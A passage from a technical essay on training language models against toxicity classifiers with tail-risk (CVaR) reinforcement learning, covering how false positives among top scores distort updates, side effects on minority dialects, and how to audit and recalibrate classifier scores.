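Saturation also makes CVaR insensitive to changes in harm. If every text in a tail changed from a rant like Zhou's football one to a murder threat like the one above, CVaR would rise only from 0.9951 to 0.9956. It would fall by the same 0.0005 if training turned all the threats into rants. Because scores can't exceed 1, the CVaR of a tail that already averages 0.995 can rise by at most 0.005.

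Using logits removes this ceiling but also shifts the weight of the update towards the highest scores. The table shows how the total weight in the CVaR gradient is divided among four texts when the tail threshold is 0.90.

| Score | Share if the reward uses scores | Share if it uses logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 35% | 37% |
| 0.995 | 37% | 48% |

The text at 0.995 gets about twice the weight of the text at 0.95 with scores, and about four times the weight with logits. If friendly swearing accounts for many of the highest scores, as Surge AI's examples suggest it might, logits give those errors more influence. This would affect RA-RLHF, which appears to use logits as rewards.

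Which of two models has the worse tail can depend on whether we average scores or logits, and no human ratings have informed that choice. Suppose one model's tail consists of two texts that both score 0.90, and another's consists of texts that score 0.75 and 0.995. The first model has the higher average score (0.90 against 0.87), but the second has the higher average logit (3.20 against 2.20).

Experiments on other tasks suggest that the form of the score matters in practice. *SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators against a classifier, found that sigmoid rewards near 0 or 1 differed so little between outputs that training almost stalled. Raw logits worked better, provided the researchers limited extreme values. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared four ways to turn a judge's probability p into a reward on mathematics and coding problems. In a small pilot, log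 p produced the largest gain in accuracy, and a yes-or-no verdict produced the smallest.

The reward log p is steep where p is low, so it separates bad outputs from each other but hardly distinguishes among good ones. The equivalent for toxicity would be log(1 − s), where s is the toxicity score. Lowering a score from 0.99 to 0.90 would then increase the reward by 2.30, almost as much as with logits, while lowering a harmless text's score from 0.01 to 0.001 would increase it by only 0.009. Unlike logits, this reward would give a model almost no incentive to further lower the scores of harmless text, but it would not address false positives at the top of the score range.

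Another option is to avoid relying on distances between scores. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes optimising a quantile, such as the score that only the worst tenth of outputs reach, when rewards have an order but no meaningful spacing. The same text is at the quantile whether the scale is scores or logits. But a quantile doesn't reflect how bad the outputs beyond it are, which CVaR is supposed to capture.

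### Logits and severity

Training on logits would make more sense if texts with higher logits tended to be worse. A classifier carries some information about severity, at least over a wide range of texts. Das, Saha and Das (2022) report in *Which one is more toxic?* that the winning entry in Jigsaw's severity competition agreed with the majority of raters on 81% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own simple model, which weighted fragments of words, reached 79%.

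These figures probably overstate how well an ordinary toxicity score would do. Das and colleagues built severity into much of their training data by hand, for instance by giving a "severe toxic" label three times the weight of a "toxic" one. The pairs also included comments from outside the top band, and comments within it should be harder to tell apart. Some pairs were hard even for people. When Das and colleagues reviewed their best single model's 100 largest errors, they considered 29 pairs equally toxic and thought the raters had chosen wrongly in 68.

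Guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, also crowd their predictions into a narrow range. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions, safe or unsafe, with 90% to 100% confidence.

*BingoGuard* (2025) tested whether that confidence tracks severity. The researchers prepared 988 responses to harmful requests, and human annotators checked each one's severity level on a four-level scale. LlamaGuard3's average probability of "unsafe" was above 0.9 at every level and did not rise steadily with severity. The model flagged only 10% of the mildest responses, so the average presumably covers just the responses it flagged. Its probability therefore indicated little about how severe a flagged response was.

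The probabilities ranked responses by severity better than their averages suggest. LlamaGuard3 ranked responses inconsistently with their severity for 56 (20%) of 279 requests that each had several responses. Random ranking would have been inconsistent for at least half. The rate was 25% for MD-Judge, another guard model. It was 29% for BingoGuard's own model, even though that model's training included severity labels and its average probabilities followed severity more closely.

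*SEA-Guard* (2026) found a similar weakness in how guard models score text about Southeast Asian cultures. It grouped texts into three severity levels based on human ratings, and the scores from Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma overlapped heavily between levels. A guard model trained for the region separated the levels better but still had trouble with the middle one.

People can grade offensiveness much more finely than the classifier does. For *Ruddit* (2021), crowdworkers saw four Reddit comments at a time and chose the most and the least offensive. Each of the 6,000 comments received 48 judgements, and scores from two random halves of the judgements had a correlation of 0.88. The scores formed a bell curve instead of piling up at one end. A BERT model trained on them predicted the scores of unseen comments with a correlation of 0.87. Toxic-bert has the same underlying architecture,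 so its difficulty with degrees of harm probably comes from training on yes-or-no labels.

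## What happens to a model trained on false positives?

Every set of outputs has a worst fraction α, even if nothing in it is harmful. Tail training therefore always has texts to make less likely. As training makes toxic outputs rare, harmless ones take their place in the tail.

### How much of the tail can be toxic?

Suppose a model writes N outputs, and human raters would call a share p of them toxic. The tail contains αN texts, and at most pN of them can be toxic, because no more toxic texts exist. Therefore

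toxic share of the tail ≤ pN / (αN) = p/α.

The limit applies even to a perfect classifier. With 1,000 outputs, α = 0.05 and five toxic outputs left, the tail has 50 texts, and at least 45 of them are harmless. If the classifier ranks two of the five toxic texts below the cut, 47 of the 50 are harmless. Half of the tail can be toxic only if at least 2.5% of all outputs are toxic.

In its final rounds, RA-RLHF updated GPT-2 on the worst 26 texts in each batch of 128. If 1% of outputs were toxic, a batch would contain 1.3 toxic texts on average, so about 95% of the texts used in the update would be harmless. Using a smaller fraction of each batch (a smaller α) raises the share that can be toxic but leaves very little to train on.

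Liu and colleagues define the tail separately for each prompt, which can make the toxic share even smaller. Say the 1,000 outputs are 20 continuations of each of 50 prompts, and all five toxic ones continue the same prompt. At α = 0.05, each prompt contributes its single worst continuation, so the tail has one toxic text and 49 harmless ones.

### Do low scores keep the updates small?

The CVaR gradient weights each text by how far its score is above the threshold q, and most harmless texts score only slightly above it. In the example with 50 texts in the tail, suppose q is 0.02, the five toxic texts score 0.95 and the 45 harmless ones score 0.04. The table shows the toxic texts' share of the update's total weight. In the last column, five of the harmless texts are false positives that also score 0.95.

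| Weighting | Toxic texts' share | Share with five false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 10% |
| Distance in logits | 52% | 35% |
| Distance in scores | 84% | 46% |

When distances are measured in scores, the 45 harmless texts have little influence as long as the classifier scores them low. If training removed all toxic texts and no false positives remained, the total weight would fall by more than four fifths, and the updates would shrink with it. But false positives in the top band keep their full weight, so they dominate the update if they remain after the toxic texts are gone.

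Many implementations remove even this protection. RA-RLHF drops the distance weights, and the code that Chaudhary and colleagues describe also whitens PPO's advantages, which are the gaps between the rewards and a trained predictor's estimates. Whitening normally shifts the advantages to an average of 0 and rescales them to a standard deviation of 1, so a tail of harmless texts with nearly equal scores produces advantages as large as those from a tail full of abuse.

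Whitening can also reverse the direction of the update for some toxic texts. For example, if a tail contains eight false positives that score 0.99 and twelve toxic texts that score 0.93, and the predictor expects the same reward for all of them, whitening gives the false positives an advantage of −1.22 and the toxic texts +0.82. PPO makes outputs with positive advantages more likely, so this update would encourage the toxic texts, whereas the exact CVaR gradient would discourage all 20. Real updates are more complicated because the code computes advantages token by token and includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

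That penalty offers only limited protection. Chaudhary and colleagues adjust its strength during training to hold the model at a target distance from its starting point. If the model stays closer than the target, the penalty weakens, though their settings let it fall by only about half over the 288 rounds. The penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't determine whether it moves away from abuse or from harmless swearing.

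Liu and colleagues keep the distance from the threshold in their gradient. This approach beat RA-RLHF in most cases when they trained a separate model for each risk level, and they suggest that selecting a hard tail may be less effective. They measured toxicity with toxic-bert, so the comparison cannot show whether false positives caused the difference. Their algorithm can also run on PPO, but an implementation that normalises advantages would lose the protection again.

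Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, raises the same problem. It generates several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After normalisation, both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Toxicity scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 would give the same three values.

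Several studies outside toxicity have examined this effect. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when rewards are noisy, the error in GRPO's gradient estimate has a lower limit inversely proportional to the rewards' variance, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the limit. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which includes control tasks, normalisation gave starting points with almost no variation in results as much weight as those the model could learn most from. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that no longer dividing by the standard deviation improved performance when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference in mathematics, where answers were either right or wrong. Toxicity scores are also finely graded, so the improvement is the more relevant result.

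Developers still have reasons to normalise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that it can make training more stable. In *GDPO* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to call software tools with separate rewards for correctness and format, and 76% of its outputs had the correct format with normalisation, compared with none without it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* multiplies every advantage by a fixed factor of 6 instead of dividing, which preserves the difference between large and small gaps, and its training improved faster with this method.

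Even without normalisation, small scores may not produce small updates, because most fine-tuning code uses the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so if the gradients shrink gradually, the updates shrink much less.

### Side effects of training on toxicity scores

The only measured side effect of CVaR training on general language ability is a rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed set of real texts (lower is better). On non-toxic text from RealToxicityPrompts, Chaudhary and colleagues report a perplexity of 122.8 for GPT-2 after fine-tuning on non-toxic text, 147.3 after ordinary RLHF and 155.2 after RA-RLHF. Most of the increase comes from reinforcement learning in general, and training on the tail raises perplexity about 5% above ordinary RLHF. Each figure comes from a single training run. In a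 separate experiment on the tone of film reviews, perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6 as α fell from 0.4 to 0.2.

These averages don't show whether the damage is concentrated in particular topics or dialects. The best evidence comes from two 2021 studies of other detoxification methods.

Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering training data by Perspective score affected a model's ability to predict text. The table gives each model's loss, the average negative log-probability per token, on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and on those it scored 0.5 or higher. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

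| Removed documents scoring above | Documents kept | Loss, scores below 0.1 | Loss, scores of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The two milder filters hardly affected how well the model predicted low-scoring text. With the strictest filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, and some of that drop may come from having less training data, whatever the removed documents contained.

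Most of what the strictest filter removed must have been harmless, since only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or more. The bound on the tail also implies that if 1% of the documents were toxic, at most 1.3% of the removed ones could be.

Filtering raised the model's loss more on text about and by marginalised groups. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model's loss was almost the same for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African American English already had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

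Even a perfect classifier might cause some of this damage, because abuse often names its targets, and removing the abuse also removes those names. But there is so little toxic text to remove that false positives and low-scoring harmless documents probably account for much of the damage.

A model can also strongly avoid a topic with little increase in its loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering a model's outputs raises the loss per token by at most −(1/n) log ε, where n is the length of the text in tokens and ε is the filter's lowest acceptance rate. If a filter accepts only one in 100 texts about women, for example, the loss on a 100-token text about women rises by no more than 0.046 per token. Tail training could reduce how often a model writes about a subject by as much and barely change its perplexity.

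In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to detoxify a version of GPT-2. With PPLM, one of the four, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

Stronger steering widened such gaps. GeDi, another of the four methods, uses a second, smaller language model to steer each word choice. Without it, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. Such strong steering would make a model useless for ordinary purposes, so the trend matters more than the extreme value.

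Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were worse for African American English in topic, fluency and style. For example, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often when the tweets were in African American English as when they were in White-aligned English.

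One of the four methods used no classifier and fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments that raters had labelled non-toxic. It still did more harm to minority language, which suggests that biased labels can cause the damage even without classifier errors. Xu and colleagues blame both annotators who mistake the dialect for abuse and the large share of abuse that targets minorities. They acknowledge that the change from online comments to tweets explains some of the general loss of quality.

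Neither study used CVaR. A data filter determines what a model can learn, whereas tail training changes a model that already knows the language. Tail training might therefore do less damage, particularly with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both studies also used models far weaker than those of 2026.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly examine filters and training data rather than the resulting models. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on language models and tests the filters found in them. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups less well represented in the data. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that current open training collections often underrepresent and misrepresent African American English.

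*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four data filters and three guard models on sentences from the web. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guard model flagged. These figures probably overstate how often the systems flag sentences wrongly, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also weighed the downsides of removal, so they might have kept a sentence they considered toxic.

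Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of those mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama-Guard flagged 38% and 22%. A filter based on a list of sexual words showed a similar gap. Only the 500-sentence sample had human judgements, so these differences could partly reflect what the sentences said about each group.

Some evidence also suggests that toxicity classifiers are not the main cause of poor coverage. *SLAyiNG* (2025) measured how well a one-billion-parameter model predicted individual queer slang terms. The model's performance did not correlate significantly with the toxicity scores from its data pipeline, but it did correlate with the scores for text quality. The researchers suspect that quality filters do more than toxicity filters to keep the slang out of the training data. The study could have missed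 a weak effect of toxicity scores, and its result concerns data filtering, not reinforcement learning.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured lost coverage in a current chat model after training against a toxicity classifier. Liu and colleagues applied CVaR training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a more capable model than GPT-2, but they evaluated rewards and control of the risk level, not coverage of topics or dialects.

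### Is over-caution cheap?

A developer might accept all of this for the sake of safety. A model that avoids a few harmless sentences can usually say the same thing in other words, and a credible threat may do far more harm than 45 bland replies do good. Welbl and colleagues found that their detoxified models wrote almost as well as the untreated model. Ratings for comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt differed from the untreated model's by at most 1%, and ratings for grammar by at most 4%.

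This defence works best when the harmless texts in the tail have nothing in common. Each one pushes the model in a different direction, and the pushes mostly cancel out. The sum of 400 equal pushes in random directions is only about 20 times as large as a single push, because it grows with the square root of their number. If all 400 texts push in the same direction, the sum is 400 times as large.

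A classifier's errors are systematic. It gives the same text the same score every time, and its false positives share cues such as swear words and the names of groups. Training on them teaches the model to avoid those cues, which affects many more texts than the ones in the high-scoring tail. This would not show up in the quality ratings, since a model can change the subject and still write a clear, grammatical sentence.

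The lost texts can also be useful. Students in the study by Stranisci and colleagues marked 76 sentences as worth keeping for their practical information. A toxicity classifier had flagged one that explained how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. A model that avoids such descriptions is less helpful to people with warts and no safer.

False positives also draw training away from real harm. If an implementation fixes the size of each update, any weight on false positives reduces the weight on toxic texts. Similarly, if it limits how far the model may move from its starting point, false positives use up some of that distance. Because the classifier's precision falls after detoxification, each further round may achieve less. Welbl and colleagues warned that pushing automatic scores still lower might only make the side effects worse.

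A developer who wants no profanity can get that more directly with a word filter or a profanity classifier. For a general-purpose model, the defence is weak when the false positives share a cue, and the evidence so far suggests they often do.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, one on raw scores and the other on scores corrected for errors in the top band. No published study seems to have done this.

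Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, came closest to testing this. They trained GPT-2 with PPO, using a toxicity classifier that also learned to recognise which social groups a comment mentions, a design meant to reduce bias against those groups. On toxic prompts, the highest Perspective score among 20 continuations fell from an average of 0.64 to 0.17. The model also beat the alternatives on prompts about gender, race and religion.

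The alternatives were the original GPT-2, fine-tuning on non-toxic text, and two methods that steer the model during generation. None of them used PPO with an ordinary classifier, so the gain could come from PPO rather than from the less biased reward. Perspective also scored the results, and it makes many of the errors the new classifier was meant to avoid.

A proper comparison would need human ratings of both models' highest-scoring outputs, including some below the cutoff, and a count of how often each model still writes harmless text containing the cues that trigger false positives. It would also need prompts that produce enough outputs in the top score band. With a modern chat model and ordinary prompts, the two models' scores would hardly differ, and the experiment would probably show no effect even if false positives do serious damage elsewhere.

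## How can the top of the range be checked and recalibrated?

Correcting scores in the top band requires having people rate texts from that band, comparing their ratings with the scores, and fitting a function that converts each score into a realistic probability. The methods are old and fairly simple, but texts in the top band are rare, so they barely affect the usual accuracy figures and provide little data for fitting the usual corrections.

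### Why overall figures hide the fault

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the texts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its texts that raters judge toxic. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share toxic in bin b − average score in bin b|,

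where n_b is the number of texts in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose the top band holds 0.5% of the texts and has an average score of 0.95, but only 55% of its texts are toxic. This 40-point gap adds 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.002 to the ECE. An error of one point on all the other texts would add about five times as much. In tail training with α = 0.01, however, the tail is the highest-scoring 1% of texts, so the same band fills half of it. Even if the scores in the other half are accurate, the CVaR of the scores will be 0.2 higher than the share of toxic texts in the tail.

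The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a text's score and its label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless), has the same weakness. Correcting the whole band would improve it by only 0.0008. Some researchers report the largest gap in any bin instead, but a bin with only a few texts can have a large gap by chance. Reporting the top band separately, with the number of rated texts and a confidence interval, is more informative.

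### An audit of the top band

An audit for tail training could go as follows:

1. Generate a large number of outputs from the model in training, using the same prompts and sampling settings as the training run, and score all of them. Keep the logits too, because scores crowd together just below 1.
2. Split the top band into narrower bands and draw the same number of texts at random from each. Draw another sample from the texts below 0.9.
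3. Have several people rate each text without seeing its score.
4. Weight each band's result by the number of outputs in the band.
5. Report the precision, with an interval, for each band and for the top band as a whole.

Vidgen and colleagues recommend a similar routine to anyone who uses an abuse classifier for research. Their annotators read the election tweets in random order and did not know the scores.

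The weighting matters because equal samples over-represent the smaller bands. The table gives an invented example.

| Band | Outputs in the band | Texts rated | Judged toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 700 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.99 to 1 | 300 | 100 | 85 |

Of the 300 rated texts, 65% are toxic. But half of the outputs in the top band come from its least toxic part, and the weighted precision is 0.5 × 40% + 0.35 × 70% + 0.15 × 85% = 57%. With w_b for a band's weight, p_b for its toxic share and n_b for the number of rated texts, the standard error is

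√( Σ w_b² p_b (1 − p_b) / n_b ).

Here it is three points, which gives a 95% interval from about 51% to 63%.

The sample from below 0.9 is meant to find toxic texts that the classifier missed, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many there are. If raters read 300 of these texts and find none toxic, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If the model in the example wrote 300,000 outputs, almost 3,000 toxic texts could lie below the top band, compared with about 1,150 inside it. Sampling more heavily just below 0.9 helps, as does using a second classifier to pick out suspicious texts with low scores.

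### How many texts does it take?

For a simple random sample from the band, the number of texts needed to estimate a precision p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

The last column of the table uses the rate in Zhou's study, where about 0.14% of Mistral-Nemo's outputs scored above 0.9.

| True precision | Texts for a margin of 10 points | Texts for a margin of 5 points | Outputs needed to find the texts for 5 points |
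|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 275,000 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 230,000 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 100,000 |

Raters labelling outputs at random would have to read about 230,000 to find 323 in the top band. At three ratings per text and half a minute per rating, that would take more than 5,700 hours. Scoring the outputs first, so that raters read only those in the band, cuts this to about eight hours. The model still has to generate all 230,000 outputs, but computer time is usually much cheaper than raters' time. Zhou's 30,000 completions contained about 42 texts in the band, so a precision near 70% could be estimated only to within 14 points.

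Provocative prompts would produce high-scoring texts faster. But they also raise the base rate of toxic text, so precision measured on them would usually be higher than precision on ordinary prompts.

Reusing prompts causes a different problem, because outputs that continue the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the 323 texts came in groups of five per prompt, with a correlation of 0.3 between the labels within a group, they would carry as much information as 147 independent texts. The margin of error would grow from five points to about seven.

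Checking the very highest scores is harder still. To show that at most 0.5% of the texts scored around 0.995 are harmless, an auditor would need to rate about 600 such texts and find none harmless, and a few careless ratings would ruin the test.

### What disagreement means for a target of 0.9

Raters often disagree about toxicity. In DeepMind's detoxification study, their agreement was just under 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Annotators who labelled election tweets for Vidgen and colleagues reached only 0.37 on a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa.

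When readers agree this little, it's possible that no text deserves a score of 0.9. If 85% of readers object to each text in one half of a collection and 15% object to each text in the other half, two randomly chosen readers would disagree about a text 25.5% of the time. They would disagree 50% of the time by chance, so Krippendorff's alpha would be 0.49. A perfect predictor of the share of readers who object would score every text 0.85 or 0.15. But a collection in which half the texts split readers evenly and the rest are unanimous would have almost the same alpha, and many of its texts could deserve a score of 1. An auditor therefore can't tell from overall agreement whether high scores are justified, and has to look at the votes within the top band.

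The result also depends on how votes are combined. When most readers object to a comment, a majority verdict gives a higher figure than the share of votes. An audit should use the same rule as the classifier's training labels, which are based on the share of votes in Perspective's case and on the majority in toxic-bert's.

If the aim is only to estimate the average share of toxic votes, a fixed number of ratings is best spread over as many texts as possible, one each, because a second rating of the same text partly repeats the first. But texts in the top band are scarce, and repeated ratings help distinguish texts that readers disagree about from texts that everyone considers harmless. Suppose 70% of the votes in the band are toxic. If 70% of readers object to each text, three raters will all agree on only 37% of the texts. If instead everyone objects to 70% of the texts and considers the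 rest harmless, the raters will agree on every text.

Raters also need to use the same definition of toxicity as the annotators who labeled the classifier's training data. Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for its annotators accepted either condition alone. Because the public definition is narrower, an auditor who gives it to raters will probably measure a lower precision. Vidgen and colleagues gave their annotators only that definition, which may explain part of the gap they found. The amount of text also matters because Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that its published documentation doesn't mention.

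The choice of raters can also change the precision an audit measures. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. An audit's confidence interval covers only the random error from sampling texts, so a different panel of raters could produce a precision well outside it.

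### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Once the ratings are in, a developer can fit a function from scores to probabilities. Platt scaling assumes that the function is a sigmoid. With z for the classifier's logit, the corrected probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

Fitting finds the a and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss on the rated texts. Changing b shifts every logit by the same amount, which is the right correction if only the base rate has changed. Changing a stretches or compresses the logits.

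Platt scaling needs few labels because it fits only two parameters. But those parameters apply to the whole score range, and most of the labels usually come from below the top band. Suppose raters find 15% of the texts toxic at a score of 0.5 and 50% at 0.9. A sigmoid fitted through those two points, using the log-odds of the scores, gives a probability of 87% at a score of 0.99. If only 55% of the texts at 0.99 are toxic, a few labels there will do little to correct the curve.

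Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm sorts the rated texts by score and starts with each text's label, 0 or 1. Whenever a group of texts has a lower average than the group just below it, the algorithm merges the two, so the fitted probability rises in steps. If three bands of equal size have toxic shares of 60%, 50% and 75%, it merges the first two at 55% and leaves the third at 75%.

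ZeroEntropy's *Isotonic Regression*, an entry in a software company's glossary, says that the method needs more labels than Platt scaling and is prone to overfitting at the ends of the score range. At the top, a single text can cause this. If the highest-scored text in the sample is toxic, merging never lowers its value, so the top step of the staircase is a probability of 100%. Any new text with an equal or higher score then gets 100% too. If 70% of the texts near the top are toxic, the top step will be 100% in 70% of samples. Requiring a minimum number of rated texts per step, such as 50, would prevent this.

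Neither method can move a text with a lower score above one with a higher score, and this limit matters more for tail training. In the earlier tail of eight false positives at 0.99 and twelve toxic texts at 0.93, the false positives had 67% of the weight in the CVaR gradient. If isotonic regression maps 0.93 and 0.99 to the same probability, all 20 texts get equal weight, and the false positives' share drops to 40%. No order-preserving function can reduce it further, because a text at 0.99 always gets at least as much weight as a text at 0.93.

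Recalibration can therefore reduce the damage from false positives, but removing them from the tail requires a better classifier. Recalibration also cannot represent a score band in which higher-scoring texts are less toxic, and the negative correlations in DeepMind's study suggest that such a band may exist. Conformal control is a different method, which chooses a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate.

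### Recalibrating Perspective on election tweets

Vidgen and colleagues made the clearest published attempt to recalibrate Perspective, using their 1,000 labelled tweets. They tried isotonic regression and a spline, which is a smooth curve built from several joined pieces. They fitted the spline with a Bayesian method that also gives a range of plausible curves, and the stepped curve from isotonic regression lay within this range. They preferred the spline because it is smooth and its uncertainty is visible.

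To test the result, they fitted a curve to 80% of the tweets and applied it to the rest. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to 0.06 (lower is better), but simply lowering all the scores could have achieved roughly two thirds of that improvement, or more. Going by the annotators' counts, at most about 14% of the tweets can have had a toxic majority, and a forecast that gives every tweet a probability of 14% would then have a Brier score of about 0.12.

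The study provides little information about the top band because only 100 of the 1,000 tweets scored above 0.9, enough to measure a precision near 70% to within about nine points. Vidgen and colleagues found the curve least certain between 0.5 and 0.8, where annotators disagreed most, and suggested collecting more labels there. That makes sense for measuring abuse across a whole platform, but for tail training the extra labels should come from the range the tail occupies.

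They also recalibrated an academic hate speech classifier on a second sample of 1,000 tweets. Its corrected probability never rose above 0.4, even for its highest scores. So a recalibrated classifier may have no top band, in which case a rule that acts on probabilities of 0.9 or more would never apply.

Recalibration changed what the researchers could conclude about individual politicians. Ivan Lewis, who received only 3,700 tweets during the campaign, had two with a score above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, so the apparent level of abuse against him depended heavily on the cutoff. Calibrated probabilities can be added up instead of applying a cutoff. For example, 50 tweets with a probability of 0.2 each should include about ten toxic ones. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, adding probabilities and using a cutoff of 0.8 gave similar results for when the abuse occurred.

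Jigsaw adjusts Perspective's scores so that 0.8 remains a useful cutoff across versions. Vidgen and colleagues say this adjustment is an isotonic regression, though Jigsaw has not published the full method. Gehman and colleagues took the adjustment as grounds for reading the scores as probabilities. But Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, because Jigsaw's documentation describes adjusting them on a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic.

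These accounts are compatible because a score can be calibrated only for a particular base rate. If the two collections differ only in their base rates, one can correct the score by multiplying its odds by the base odds of the new collection.

| Base rate | Score of 0.7 means | Score of 0.9 means | Score of 0.99 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 21% | 50% | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 50% |

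The middle row matches the election tweets, where a score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody knows what share of the 8.93 million tweets in the full collection was toxic.

### How a calibration expires

Tail training can make a calibration out of date. Suppose 5% of all outputs are toxic, as are 70% of those in the top band. If training cuts the base rate to 0.5% and the classifier still puts the same shares of toxic and non-toxic texts in the band, only 18% of the texts there will be toxic. A developer who recalibrates only before training will soon be using probabilities that are far too high.

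Repeating the audit during training requires sampling more outputs as fewer of them score in the band. If only one output in 10,000 does, finding 323 texts takes more than three million outputs. At that point it may be better to stop training on the scores.

A calibration also stops being valid when the classifier changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues used Perspective to rescore texts that other researchers had scored earlier. These included the web sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, which were chosen so that each quarter of the score range had 25,000. In February 2023, less than three years after the original scoring, the top quarter had 5,228 sentences and the bottom quarter had 48,600. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

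Old outputs from language models also received lower toxicity scores than before. GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts dropped from 0.75 to 0.62, according to Pozzobon's summary of the study, although the texts were the same. A researcher who compared a new model's fresh scores with GPT-3's published ones could have mistaken the effect of the update for progress in detoxification.

Many of the lower scores look like corrections. The start of a sentence about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, went from 0.87 to 0.01, and a phrase about arthropods went from 0.84 to 0.11. Some prompts with disguised or unusual obscenities got higher scores, including one that rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The newer version may well have been more accurate, but a curve fitted to the old scores would have been wrong for the new ones. Scores for severe toxicity and threats shifted more than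 those for toxicity.

The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had scored 37 language models at different times, and some of its results were only months old. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs with a single version of Perspective, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd in the ranking by share of toxic outputs, where first is the least toxic. The least toxic models hardly moved.

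Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a benchmark adds a model. For tail training, that set should contain many texts from the top band, with their human ratings, because a random sample would consist mostly of low-scoring texts and could miss a change at the top.

A classifier with downloadable weights, such as toxic-bert, avoids this problem because a developer can keep using the same version. Its calibration will still become outdated when the texts it scores change.

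A calibration curve fitted in one language may not work in another. In *Toxic Bias* (2024), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. Italian tweets typically scored about the same as their English translations. At a cutoff of 0.7, a moderator would have removed roughly ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

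Machine translation can soften insults, which would lower the English scores. To check for this, the researchers also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English summaries of the same topics. Since encyclopedia summaries are rarely abusive in any language, the German scores were probably too high. But the study had no human ratings, so its data can't be used to fit a corrected curve for German.

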